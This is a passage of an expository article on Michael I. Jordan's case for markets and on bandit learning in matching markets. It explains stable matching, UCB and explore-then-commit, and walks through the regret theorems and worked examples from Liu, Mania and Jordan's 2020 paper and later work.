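# Michael I. Jordan's work on learning in matching markets and competing bandits

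## Jordan's case for markets, and the two theories the research joins

Learning in matching markets is a topic on the border between machine learning and economics. It concerns markets where partners are scarce and some participants can find out whom they want only by trying. On an online labour platform, for example, an employer learns how well a freelancer works by hiring them, while other employers compete for the freelancer's time. Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) formulated the problem mathematically in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (conference version 2020), and later researchers have built on that formulation.

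Michael I. Jordan, born in 1956, trained in statistics and cognitive science. He taught at MIT and then at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is now emeritus, and he holds a chair in markets and machine learning at the French institute Inria. The BBVA Foundation, which gave him a prize, credits him with early work on variational inference, a way of approximating calculations too large to do exactly, and with algorithms that spread machine learning over thousands of computers.

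### The argument of 2018 and 2019

Jordan's public case for markets grew out of a dispute about what the field called AI should try to do. In 2018 he published an essay on Medium, "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", which AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) describes as a call to tone down the hype and develop AI as a human-centric engineering discipline. He complained that public debate treated one goal, imitating human thought, as the whole field. Systems that recommend products or catch fraud make predictions from data and need nothing like a mind to do so. A working network of self-driving vehicles would resemble air traffic control more than a brain.

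The essay's most vivid example is a medical one, quoted at length in *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* on the economics blog Conversable Economist. When Jordan's wife was pregnant, a geneticist saw white spots around the heart of the fetus on an ultrasound and put the risk of Down syndrome at one in 20. Checking required amniocentesis, which had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the link between the spots and the syndrome to a British study from a decade earlier, and noticed that the newer machine had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study. He concluded that the spots were probably noise. The geneticist replied that this would explain why diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. This is an anecdote, and Jordan's estimate that many thousands of people got the same diagnosis that day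 is a rough one. But the fault he describes lay in the whole medical system, which applied a number from one setting to another, and a smarter machine in the examination room would not have fixed it.

The *Harvard Data Science Review* ran the essay with eleven commentaries in its first issue in 2019, and Jordan replied to them in "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". In one commentary, Brendan McCord asked what should guide researchers if not the brain, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be".

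Jordan replied with a science fiction story in which Martian computer scientists search Earth for something intelligent to copy. They notice the brain, but it has on the order of a hundred billion neurons, each a complicated cell, and the Martians struggle to see how abstraction and reasoning arise from them. Then they notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish it offers, every day. This supply comes from local decisions by many small participants, each with a small part of the information, and its principles look less mysterious than the brain's. The system adapts, is robust, works at small and large scale, and has worked for thousands of years. Jordan calls that intelligent by any reasonable definition.

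This answers McCord if intelligence means adapting reliably to changing conditions, because a city's food supply does that and gives engineers a second model to copy besides the brain. But if intelligence means forming abstractions and reasoning, the food supply has it only through the cooks, farmers and drivers inside it, who all have brains. Jordan's answer to this objection is that many market decisions take little thought, so engineers could mimic those and concentrate on the overall system. He gives no evidence on how many market decisions are that simple.

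The practical half of the argument is about scarcity. A website can recommend the same film to hundreds of thousands of people without making anyone worse off. But an app that recommends the best route to the airport is useful while few people use it; once many do, it sends them all down the same road and the road jams. A restaurant app can overcrowd a restaurant in the same way.

Somebody then has to decide who gets the fast road. Assigning drivers to routes arbitrarily would ease the jam but ignore that some drivers are late and others have time to spare. Jordan thinks the large technology companies are wrong to try to infer each user's wishes from ever more data. How much of a hurry a driver is in changes from day to day, and data detailed enough to reveal it would come uncomfortably close to the driver's private thoughts. His remedy is a two-way market. Street segments would bid on drivers,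 and drivers would decide in the moment how much to spend, "in some currency", for a faster trip. In the restaurant case, a recommendation system would use data on taste, budget and location to show each side a few good candidates out of tens of thousands.

Under this proposal, the platform still predicts which partners might suit whom, but leaves the last step to the people concerned. Prices reflect wealth as well as urgency, so a rich driver with a free afternoon may outbid a poor one who is about to miss a flight. How bad this problem is depends on the currency, which Jordan leaves open.

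Jordan qualifies this claim himself. He says markets are no panacea and need regulation, which takes time and experience to get right. He compares them to gravity, which sometimes brings down bridges but which civil engineers still cannot ignore. He wants microeconomics to join computer science and statistics on equal terms, and explicitly says it should not replace them. He does not oppose research on imitating human abilities, though in 2019 he thought it unrealistic to make thinking computers the main goal of information technology. He has kept this position since. In a 2020 interview with Omaar, *5 Q's for Michael I. Jordan*, he called market mechanisms "a partial way to start", and he was still arguing for collective intelligence in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026).

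A post on Conversable Economist described the argument as forceful and plausible, but said a reader might raise "all sorts of issues and concerns." Jordan's reply doesn't give a rule for who gets which table, or explain how diners rank restaurants they have never tried. Economists already had a theory of how to allocate the tables, and statisticians had a theory of how to learn by trying options.

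### Stable matching

In this research, one side of the market consists of players (such as diners or employers) and the other of arms (such as restaurants or workers). The word "arm" comes from the theory of bandits, explained below. Each player ranks the arms, each arm ranks the players, and an arm accepts one player at a time.

A matching is a set of player-arm pairs in which no player or arm appears twice. A player and an arm form a blocking pair if they would both rather have each other than what they have now. Such a pair would have a reason to abandon the matching, so a matching is called stable if it has no blocking pairs.

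Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, proved that a stable matching always exists between two separate sides, and their proof is a procedure for finding one. A stable matching may not exist when everyone comes from a single group, as roommates do. Suppose that, of four boys, A likes B best, B likes C best, C likes A best, and all three rank D last. Whichever of them rooms with D can always persuade one of the other two to room with him instead.

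In the Gale–Shapley algorithm, every player proposes to its favourite arm. An arm with several proposals provisionally keeps the player it ranks highest and rejects the rest. The players without an arm then propose to the next arm on their lists, and an arm may drop the player it is holding if a better one comes along. When there are no more rejections, the provisional pairs become final. Take a market with these preferences:

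| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Arm A | Arm B |
| Player 2 | Arm A | Arm B |
| Arm A | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| Arm B | Player 1 | Player 2 |

In round one, both players propose to arm A, which keeps player 2 and rejects player 1. In round two, player 1 proposes to arm B, which is free and accepts. Player 1 still prefers arm A, but arm A prefers player 2, so there is no blocking pair. The opposite assignment, player 1 with arm A and player 2 with arm B, is unstable because player 2 and arm A prefer each other to their assigned partners.

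The general proof of stability uses the same reasoning. If a player prefers some arm to its final partner, it must have proposed to that arm earlier and lost it to a player the arm ranks higher. An arm switches only to players it ranks higher still, so it also ranks its final partner above the player it rejected. With n players and n arms, the procedure takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is two rounds for n = 2, as in the example.

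Some markets have several stable matchings. Suppose that player 2 now likes arm B best, while everything else stays the same. If the players propose, each gets its first choice immediately. If the arms propose, each arm gets its first choice and each player gets its second. Both outcomes are stable because everyone on one side already has its first choice. When the players propose, they reach the player-optimal matching, which gives every player the best partner it has in any stable matching. When the arms propose, they reach the player-pessimal matching, which gives every player the worst partner it has in any of them.

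Gale and Shapley proved that the proposing side gets its best stable partners. An arm is "possible" for a player if some stable matching pairs them. Suppose that the first time a player loses a possible arm, arm A rejects player 1 and keeps player 2. Player 2 has not yet lost a possible arm, so it prefers arm A to every other possible one. A stable matching that gave arm A to player 1 would leave player 2 with something worse, making player 2 and arm A a blocking pair. Arm A was therefore not possible for player 1, so no player ever loses a possible arm. In the Berkeley lecture slides *Two-sided markets and bandits*, Jordan, Mania and Liu add the other half of the theorem, that the side receiving the proposals gets its worst stable partners.

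Gale and Shapley admitted that their marriage problem was "mathematical make-believe", but the procedure turned out to be useful. The economist Alvin Roth wrote in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) that it underlies a number of labour-market clearinghouses around the world and school-choice systems in Boston and New York City. Shapley and Roth won the 2012 Nobel Prize in economics for work that the Mathematical Association of America traces to the 1962 paper, which appeared in its journal.

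All of this assumes that participants know how they rank their options. Liu and colleagues point out that even models with unknown preferences usually let participants discover them in one or a few meetings, such as a single interview between a hospital and a medical graduate. Such models poorly describe an employer who hires through a website and sees work of varying quality from the same person.

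### Multi-armed bandits

Bandit theory is about someone who doesn't yet know how to rank their options. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the machine whose arm he pulls. In general, a player chooses one of K arms in each of T rounds and receives a random reward, whose average differs from arm to arm. Trying an arm to learn about it is exploration, and taking the arm that looks best so far is exploitation. The two can conflict because the player can choose only one arm per round.

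Regret measures what the player's ignorance costs. It is the average reward that the best arm would have brought over all T rounds, minus what the player can expect to earn:

R(T) = T × μ(best) − E[X(1) + X(2) + … + X(T)]

Here μ(best) is the average reward of the best arm, X(t) is the reward in round t, and E is the expected value. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and another has 0.5, the gap Δ between them is 0.1, and every pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret. A player who never learns keeps pulling the worse arm at a constant rate, so regret grows in proportion to T. Under a good method, regret grows only like the logarithm of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

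The simplest method is explore-then-commit, in which a player tries every arm h times and then stays with the one that has the highest average. Choosing h is difficult. With h = 10 and the two arms above, exploration adds only 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the regret. But ten noisy rewards from each arm can easily make the wrong one look better, and choosing it for the remaining 980 of 1,000 rounds adds 98. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the number of trials a player needs grows as 1/Δ², and halving the gap quadruples it. To set h well, a player has to know both T and Δ in advance, but Δ depends on the averages the player is trying to learn. A player who fixes h without knowing Δ can still keep regret to the order of T^(2/3), as Liu and colleagues note, but that is far more than logarithmic regret.

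The upper confidence bound (UCB) does without a fixed exploration phase. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the player computes for each arm

UCB = average reward so far + √(3 ln t / 2n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has tried that arm. An untried arm has an infinite bound and so comes first. In the ordinary bandit problem the player takes the arm with the highest bound. After 100 rounds with three arms, the figures might be these:

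| Arm | Tries | Average reward | Margin | UCB | UCB rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 3 |
| B | 30 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1 |

UCB ranks the arms in the reverse order of their averages. Arm C has the lowest average, but ten tries are weak evidence, so the player tries it next. If its average stays at 0.40, eight more tries bring its bound down to 1.02, just below that of arm B, and the player moves on to arm B. While the player neglects an arm, its margin slowly grows with t, so the player never abandons an arm for good.

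The player can choose a worse arm for only three reasons. Bad luck may have made the best arm's observed average too low, good luck may have made the worse arm's too high, or the player may have tried the worse arm too few times to detect the gap between them. The proof sketch by Jordan and colleagues shows that luck of either kind accounts for only a constant number of mistakes on average, while the shortage of tries ends as the player keeps choosing the arm. On average, the player chooses an arm with gap Δ at most 5 + 6 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds. For T = 10,000, that is about 1,390 times for a gap of 0.2 and about 5,530 for a gap of 0.1. These are upper limits, but they show how many rounds it can take to tell similar arms apart.

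In the bandit problem, a single gambler has every machine to himself, and in Gale and Shapley's market, participants already know their preferences. Employers on a labour platform have to compete for workers and learn about them from finished jobs. A worker can do only one job at a time, so when two employers ask for the same worker, one gets the work done and the other gets no reward and learns nothing new about the worker's quality. One employer's exploration can therefore interfere with another's, and one employer's mistaken ranking can change everyone else's partners. The Berkeley slides introduce this complication with the words "Let's add a competing player!" The research joins the two theories by asking what happens when players must learn their preferences while competing for the same arms.

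## The 2020 paper: learning while competing for partners

Das and Kamenica (2005) made the first attempt to put bandit learners into a matching market, using a computer simulation in *Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market*. Over 30,000 rounds, five women asked out five men, and both sides learned from noisy experience how much they valued each partner. Everyone agreed on who was desirable, with the best partner worth 10 per date and the worst worth 6. Each person usually chose the option that looked best so far but sometimes chose at random, doing so less often as time went on.

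When a central matchmaker ran the Gale–Shapley algorithm on everyone's current rankings, every simulated market settled into the stable matching. When each woman instead made one offer per round and each man chose among the offers he got, only 32% of markets became stable with little early exploration, but nearly all did with a great deal of it. When the men had to answer each offer before seeing the next one, between 5% and 22% of markets became stable.

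In one run, the second-best man was dating the best woman and turned everyone else down, so the other women learned not to ask him. Then the best woman found that she could get a better partner. The other men each moved up a place, and he ended up with the worst woman.

These simulations show that good learning can lead to a bad matching, depending on how the market brings people together. They cover only one small market with identical tastes and don't establish how long learning takes in general. Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by letting only one side learn, and proved theorems about it.

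### The model

There are N players and K arms, with N ≤ K so that there is an arm for everyone. In each round, every player selects an arm. If several players select the same arm, it accepts the one it ranks highest, and the others get a reward of zero. The accepted player gets a random reward whose average depends on both the player and the arm. The arms' rankings of the players are fixed and known from the start. Players can't see each other's rewards.

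The paper's main example is an online labour market. Employers have a steady stream of similar tasks, such as labelling pictures, and the reward is how well a worker does the task. Workers already know which tasks they prefer, perhaps because of the pay, and each takes the offered task they like best. An arm may also be a resource without preferences, in which case its "ranking" represents how good the players are at securing it.

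Ordinary regret compares a gambler's earnings with those from the best arm. In a market this standard is too strict, because a player's favourite arm may always prefer somebody else. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each player's earnings with what it would get from its partner in a stable matching. Das and Kamenica had done the same, but their market had only one stable matching. If there are several, player i has two kinds of stable regret:

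Optimal regret = T × μᵢ(best stable arm) − E[Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(T)]

Pessimal regret = T × μᵢ(worst stable arm) − E[Xᵢ(1) + … + Xᵢ(T)]

Here μᵢ is player i's average reward from an arm, Xᵢ(t) is the player's reward in round t, and the best and worst stable arms are the player's partners in the player-optimal and player-pessimal matchings. Low optimal regret guarantees low pessimal regret, but the reverse is false. A player who spends every round with its worst stable arm has zero pessimal regret, but its optimal regret grows in proportion to T if it has a better stable arm. Either kind of regret can be negative, because other players' mistakes may let a player have a better arm than it could keep in any stable matching.

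### Explore-then-commit with a platform

In the paper's first method, a central platform assigns players to arms. For the first hK rounds, the platform rotates the players so that each tries every arm h times without conflicts. Each player then ranks the arms by average reward and submits its ranking. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm once, with the players proposing, and keeps the resulting matching for the remaining rounds.

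Theorem 1 in the paper limits the optimal regret of each player:

Optimal regret ≤ h × (sum of the player's gaps) + (T − hK) × (its largest gap) × NK × exp(−hΔ²/4)

A player's gap for an arm is the average reward of the player's best stable arm minus the average reward of that arm. Δ is the smallest positive gap of any player in the market. The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from committing to a bad matching, multiplied by an upper bound on the probability of doing so.

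That probability is manageable because each player only needs to avoid ranking a worse arm above its best stable arm. Other errors in the ranking do no harm. If every player meets this condition, the player-optimal matching is still stable under the submitted rankings, because any arm that a player ranks above its partner is truly better and prefers its own partner to that player. The Gale–Shapley algorithm then gives every player a partner at least as good as in that matching. For each player–arm pair, the chance of a harmful error is at most exp(−hΔ²/4), and there are at most NK such pairs.

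To balance the two terms, the paper sets h = (4/Δ²) log(1 + TΔ²N/4), or one if that is larger. For two players, two arms and 10,000 rounds, this gives:

| Smallest gap Δ | Tries per arm (h) | Exploration rounds in all | Limit on the chance of a harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 530 | about 1,060 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1,573 | about 3,150 | 8% |

Halving the gap roughly triples the exploration. Keeping the same certainty would take four times as much, but each extra try now reduces the risk by less, so the formula allows more risk in exchange for stopping sooner. With this choice of h, regret grows only logarithmically with T. But the platform has to know both T and Δ beforehand, as does a single gambler using this method.

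### One player's small gap, another's large loss

A single gambler can get by without knowing Δ, because a gap too small to detect is also too small to cost much. In a market, such a gap may cost somebody else a great deal, as an example in the paper shows:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Arm A | Arm B |
| Player 2 | Arm B | Arm A |
| Arm A | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| Arm B | Player 1 | Player 2 |

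Suppose that both arms prefer player 1. Player 1 earns 0.01 on average from arm A and nothing from arm B, while player 2 earns nothing from arm A and 1 from arm B. In the only stable matching, both players get their first choice. But player 1 gets whichever arm it ranks first, and player 2 gets the other. If player 1 ranks the arms in the wrong order when the platform commits, it loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, while player 2 can lose almost 10,000, even if it knows its own preferences perfectly.

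To detect a gap of 0.01 reliably, player 1 needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 tries, which is the whole length of the game. In general, if player 1's gap is below 1/√T, player 2's regret can grow in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues also note that the usual rules for deciding when to stop exploring don't help, because they depend on the rewards, which the platform doesn't see.

Later work confirms that the dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable in some markets. Sankararaman and colleagues proved in 2021 that when all arms rank the players alike and no platform assigns partners, regret must be at least of the order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (Wang and Li, 2025) gives an algorithm that achieves this bound.

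The second term also appears in the ordinary bandit problem, where a gambler tries a worse arm about log T/Δ² times and loses only Δ each time. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) explains that the first term comes from collisions with other players who are still exploring. If a higher-ranked rival tries a player's stable arm log T/Δ² times, the player loses the arm's entire reward each time.

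### UCB with a platform

Liu and colleagues' second method needs neither T nor Δ. In every round, each player ranks the arms by upper confidence bound and sends the ranking to the platform. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm to assign partners, and the players update their bounds with the rewards they receive. A player who already knows its preferences can submit them directly, whereas explore-then-commit would make it try every arm anyway.

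Theorem 5 states that every player's pessimal regret grows at most like log T. The proof counts mistakes:

1. In a truly stable matching, each player has at least its worst stable arm. Pessimal regret can therefore build up only in rounds when the matching is unstable.
2. An unstable matching has a blocking pair, such as player 1 and arm A, where player 1 currently has the worse arm B.
3. The matching was stable under the rankings that the platform received. Player 1 must therefore have ranked arm B above arm A, which means that arm B had the higher upper confidence bound.
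4. Player 1 receives arm B in that round and learns more about it. By the usual UCB argument, this particular mistake can happen on average at most 5 + 6 log T/Δ² times, where Δ is player 1's gap between the two arms.

Adding up the possible mistakes gives a limit on the number of unstable rounds. The full theorem picks the smallest collection of mistakes that accounts for every harmful matching. A simpler version counts all of them, and limits a player's regret to its largest gap times

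6NK² + 12NK log T/Δ²

where Δ is now the smallest gap between any two arms for any player. This is a very loose limit. With 20 players, 20 arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, the expression exceeds T until about 7.7 million rounds have passed. Before then it is weaker than the obvious fact that a player can't lose more than its largest gap in every round.

The limit is much tighter in markets with more structure. If each player and its stable arm are each other's first choice, the full theorem gives each player the same guarantee as a gambler with no competitors. If all players rank the arms alike and all arms rank the players alike, the top player faces an ordinary bandit problem. In the market of 20 described above, with neighbouring arms 0.1 apart, the theorem limits the top player's regret to about 2,060 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a worst possible loss of 19,000.

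Liu and colleagues simulated this market 50 times. The top player's regret grew more slowly than T, as the theorem requires. The lowest-ranked player had negative regret because its stable partner is the worst arm, and a better one may become free whenever a higher-ranked player tries a poor arm. The paper's other simulations cover the two-player market above, where a smaller gap for player 1 led to larger regret, and a three-player market described next. All three simulations use synthetic rewards drawn from normal distributions, so they illustrate the theorems but provide no evidence about real employers or workers.

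### A mistake that costs its maker nothing

Since the players do the proposing, one might expect them to end up with their best stable arms. But Theorem 5 covers only pessimal regret, which Jordan and colleagues call "a puzzle" in their lecture slides. The paper's explanation is a market with three players and three arms:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
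| Player 2 | Arm B | Arm A | Arm C |
| Player 3 | Arm C | Arm A | Arm B |
| Arm A | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 1 |
| Arm B | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| Arm C | Player 3 | Player 1 | Player 2 |

If all players submit their true rankings, each proposes to a different arm and gets its first choice. Now suppose that player 3 mistakenly ranks arm A above arm C. The platform's calculation then runs as follows:

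1. Players 1 and 3 propose to arm A, and player 2 proposes to arm B. Arm A keeps player 3 and rejects player 1.
2. Player 1 proposes to arm B, which prefers it to player 2 and drops player 2.
3. Player 2 proposes to arm A, which prefers it to player 3 and drops player 3.
4. Player 3 proposes to arm C, which accepts.

Player 3 still gets arm C, its true favourite, so the mistake doesn't reduce its reward. Players 1 and 2 have swapped arms, and each has its second choice. This is the player-pessimal matching, and it is stable under the true preferences because every arm has its favourite player. Every player therefore has zero pessimal regret, even though players 1 and 2 earn less in every round than they would under the player-optimal matching.

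Player 3 could discover the mistake only by trying arm A, but the platform never assigns it that arm as long as players 1 and 2 rank correctly. Its estimate for arm A therefore doesn't change and the margin never shrinks, so arm A stays at the top of its ranking. The optimal regret of players 1 and 2 then grows in proportion to T.

This can start without bad luck. The margin on a neglected arm keeps growing, so player 3 will eventually rank arm A first even if the player's estimates are accurate. A lone gambler would then try arm A, find it worse and go back to arm C. In this market, player 3 asks for arm A but receives arm C, so it gets no new reward from arm A that would correct its ranking.

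The authors simulated the example with a gap of only 0.05 between arms A and C for player 3, and gaps of 1 between neighbouring arms for the other two. Averaged over 100 trials, the optimal regret of players 1 and 2 grew linearly. So the 2020 paper offers a choice between a method that finds the best stable matching if given Δ, and one that does not need Δ but may settle on the worst stable matching. Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, later removed the need to choose.

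### Can a player gain by misreporting?

When preferences are known and the players propose, the Gale–Shapley algorithm gives no single player a reason to lie about its ranking. Explore-then-commit keeps this property, because players can't influence which arms they explore and submit only one ranking that counts. With UCB, players submit a ranking in every round, so a player might submit a false one to change what its rivals learn and benefit from their mistakes later.

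Liu and colleagues prove that when one player deviates and all the others follow UCB, the deviating player's optimal regret can be negative by at most order log T, whatever rankings it submits. Any matching that gives this player a better arm than its best stable one is unstable, and has a blocking pair that includes one of the other players, who must have ranked two arms wrongly. UCB limits those errors to order log T, which limits the deviating player's gain to the same order.

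If the market has only one stable matching, no player can gain much by departing from UCB. A player who follows UCB has regret of at most order log T, and deviating can't push that regret far below zero. In this sense the method is incentive compatible.

The theorem limits how far a player can rise above its best stable arm, but if there are several stable matchings, it doesn't limit how much a player can gain by moving from its worst stable arm to its best. In the three-player market, player 1 would gain a full unit of reward per round if it could get arm A back. The paper leaves open whether a player can achieve this by misreporting. The result also doesn't cover several players who deviate together, or arms that misrepresent their rankings.

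Incentives remained a problem for later algorithms. In *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*, Kong and Li (2024) found that one method relied so heavily on cooperation that a single player could gain a lot by deviating, while others suffered linear regret. They designed an alternative.

### Without a platform

Both methods depend on a platform that collects rankings and assigns every partner. The last algorithm in the 2020 paper is a version of explore-then-commit that players can run by themselves, in three stages:

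1. For HK rounds, each player repeatedly goes through all the arms in a random order. It updates its estimates only when it wins the arm.
2. The players carry out the Gale–Shapley algorithm by making real proposals. In each round, a player tries the arm with the highest average among those on which it has not yet lost a conflict in this stage.
3. Each player stays with the last arm it won.

The second stage works because the algorithm needs only proposals and rejections, and a lost conflict serves as a rejection. The paper allows N rounds for this stage, which isn't always enough. The three-player calculation above took four rounds, and if it had stopped after three, player 3 would have kept asking for an arm it always lost to player 2. Kong and Li give N² steps as a safe limit. The number of extra rounds doesn't depend on T, so adding them doesn't change the growth rate of the regret.

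Exploration is the larger source of regret. Without a platform to keep players apart, even an arm's least preferred player wins it with probability at least (1 − 1/K)^(N−1), which is one half for two players and two arms, and about 38% for 20 of each. Under the regret formula, players therefore need more exploration for the same certainty. In the two-player market with a gap of 0.2, they need four times as much, or about 4,240 of the 10,000 rounds instead of 1,060. The players must also know T and Δ to choose H well, and must all change stages at the same time.

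Liu and colleagues presented the scheme mainly to motivate the search for a better one. Its weaknesses matter because most online marketplaces have no central clearinghouse to assign partners. A follow-up paper, *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020), made this point and noted that the first paper had left finding a viable algorithm for such markets as an open problem.

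## Later theorems: no central platform, better matches, payments and fairness

### Choosing arms without a platform

In their follow-up paper, whose journal version appeared in 2021, Liu and colleagues let the players choose arms for themselves. Players can see who won each arm. They also know which rivals each arm ranks above them, or can find out by losing conflicts. Every player starts with a random arm, and in each later round does the following:

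1. With a fixed probability λ, it repeats its last choice.
2. Otherwise, it rules out every arm that accepted a higher-ranked player in the last round.
3. It selects the arm with the highest upper confidence bound among those that remain.
4. If it wins the arm, it updates its estimate with the reward.

Ruling out arms in this way works because players who have learned enough rarely move. When all arms rank the players alike, the top player never loses a conflict, so it faces an ordinary bandit problem. Once it settles on an arm, the second player stops colliding with it, and so on down the ranking. In such a market the players don't need the random repeats, and regret grows like log T. The upper bound on a player's regret grows with the cube of its rank, but only in proportion to its rank with a platform.

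When the arms rank the players differently, the second step can trap the players in a cycle of collisions. Suppose both players prefer arm A, arm A ranks player 1 first, and arm B ranks player 2 first. If both start with arm A, player 1 wins. Player 2 must then avoid arm A, so it goes to arm B. Player 1 has never tried arm B, so its bound there is infinite and it goes to arm B too, where it loses and learns nothing. In the next round both return to arm A, and without random repeats they keep colliding forever.

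With random repeats, players escape such loops, and pessimal regret grows at most like log² T for any preferences. The proof relies on an older theorem by Abeledo and Rothblum: from any unstable matching, some sequence of at most N⁴ steps leads to a stable one, if in each step one player moves to its best available arm while everyone else stays put. The chance that exactly the right player moves in a given round is at least p = (1 − λ)λ^(N−1), so the chance of the whole sequence may be as small as p^(N⁴). Apart from a constant factor, the limit on regret is

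N⁵K² log² T / (Δ² p^(N⁴+1))

Even with the best choice of λ, dividing by p^(N⁴+1) multiplies the limit by about 17 billion for two players and by about 10⁶⁸ for three. Actual performance seems far better. Liu and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds in markets with 5 to 20 players and random preferences. Larger markets took longer to become stable, but the time grew much more slowly than exponentially. They ran only ten markets of each size, and random preferences may avoid the worst cases. Earlier research had found that comparable random procedures can take exponentially long even when everyone knows their preferences.

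### How one player can exploit the others' caution

If all arms rank the players alike, a player who departs from these rules while the others follow them can gain at most order log T. It can get a better arm than its stable one only after a higher-ranked player has made a mistake, and it has no way to cause such mistakes. If the arms rank the players differently, it may have one, as in this market from the paper:

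| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Arm A | Arm C | Arm B |
| Player 2 | Arm B | Arm A | Arm C |
| Player 3 | Arm A | Arm C | Arm B |
| Arm A | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 3 |
| Arm B | Player 3 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| Arm C | Player 3 | Player 1 | Player 2 |

In the only stable matching, player 3 has arm C. It would prefer arm A, which ranks it last. Player 3 now selects arms B, C and A in turn. If the others have learned their preferences and nobody happens to repeat a choice, the same three rounds recur:

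| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins arm A | loses arm B to player 3 | wins arm B |
| 2 | loses arm A to player 2 | wins arm A | wins arm C |
| 3 | loses arm B to player 2 | wins arm B | wins arm A |

Player 3 takes arm B in round 1, which drives player 2 to arm A in round 2. Player 1 then avoids arm A in round 3, just when player 2 returns to arm B, so arm A is free. If arms A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 3 to player 3, it earns 14 every three rounds instead of 9. Player 1 did nothing wrong but gets its stable arm only a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that player 3's gain can grow in proportion to T when λ is below 1/4 and player 3 values arm A highly enough.

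### Reaching the best stable matching

These guarantees concern pessimal regret, so players may still end up with their worst stable arms. Basu and colleagues found an algorithm with low optimal regret in 2021, but Kong and Li report that its regret bound is of order K log^(1+s) T + 2^((1/Δ²)^(1/s)), where s is a setting of the algorithm. With s = 1 and a gap Δ of 0.1, the second term is 2¹⁰⁰. A larger s shrinks that term but raises the exponent on the logarithm.

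Kong and Li removed the exponential term by organising the exploration:

1. **Numbering.** For N rounds, every player without a number proposes to the same arm. The arm accepts its favourite, who takes the number of that round and drops out.
2. **Exploring.** The players use their numbers to rotate through the arms without conflicts, in stretches of 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. After each stretch, a player computes an interval of average reward ± √(6 log T / n) for each arm, where n is its number of tries. It is ready when the intervals separate its N favourite arms from each other and from the rest.
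3. **Signalling.** In one extra round after each stretch, ready players propose to the arm with their own number and the others sit out. Once N arms have a partner, everyone knows that everyone is ready.
4. **Proposing.** As in the 2020 scheme without a platform, the players carry out the Gale–Shapley algorithm with real proposals and keep the arms they get.

A player needs to rank only its N favourite arms, because once N arms have received a proposal, every player has a partner. Under the 2020 UCB method, a player could keep misjudging an arm that the platform never gave it. The rotation fixes this by having every player try every arm until there is enough data to determine the ranking. Optimal regret is at most of order K log T/Δ² for any preferences, where Δ is the smallest gap among any player's N + 1 favourite arms.

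The players don't need to know Δ, but they explore for longer as a result. The proof guarantees that they finish exploring within 96 log T/Δ² tries of each arm. With a gap of 0.2 and T = 10,000, that is about 22,000 tries per arm, more than the 10,000 rounds in the game. The 2020 method with a platform, which knows the gap, explores for only about 1,060 rounds in a market of two players and two arms. In a game of a million rounds, Kong and Li's exploration would take at most about 133,000 rounds in that market. Their players must also know T, see whom each arm accepts, and start together, because a player who arrived late would have no number. The conflict-avoiding rules of Liu and colleagues have no stages, so players can come and go.

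When there are as many players as arms, Kong and Li's limit has the same order as the lower bound of N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ that Sankararaman and colleagues proved for markets where all arms rank the players alike. When there are far more arms than players, Kong and Li's limit is higher. For example, with 5 players, 100 arms and a gap of 0.1, the K/Δ² in their limit is 10,000, while the N/Δ² + K/Δ in the lower bound is 1,500.

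The 2025 algorithm by Wang and Li closes this difference by using the shared ranking. The top player runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, and each player below it does the same with the arms that no higher-ranked player is currently using. Players can therefore drop a clearly bad arm early instead of trying it as often as the others. They keep their choices fixed for blocks of about log T rounds. A player that changes its arm between blocks signals the change by selecting every arm in turn, which causes collisions that the other players notice. The method requires every arm to rank the players in the same order, so it remains open whether players can learn as fast in markets where the rankings differ.

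### Letting money change hands

In all these models, players can't offer to pay for an arm they badly want. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which Jordan co-wrote, studies a platform that chooses both the matching and a payment within each pair. The platform starts without knowing either side's preferences and learns them from both sides' noisy feedback. With payments, an outcome is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no player and arm could agree on a payment that would make both better off.

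Suppose that the four possible pairs create these joint values, which a payment can divide in any way:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Player 2 | 8 | 2 |

Player 1 and arm A are the most valuable pair, but matching them leaves player 2 with arm B, for a total value of 12. Matching player 1 with arm B and player 2 with arm A gives a total of 14. Shapley and Shubik proved in 1971 that with payments a stable outcome always has the highest possible total, so only the second matching can be stable.

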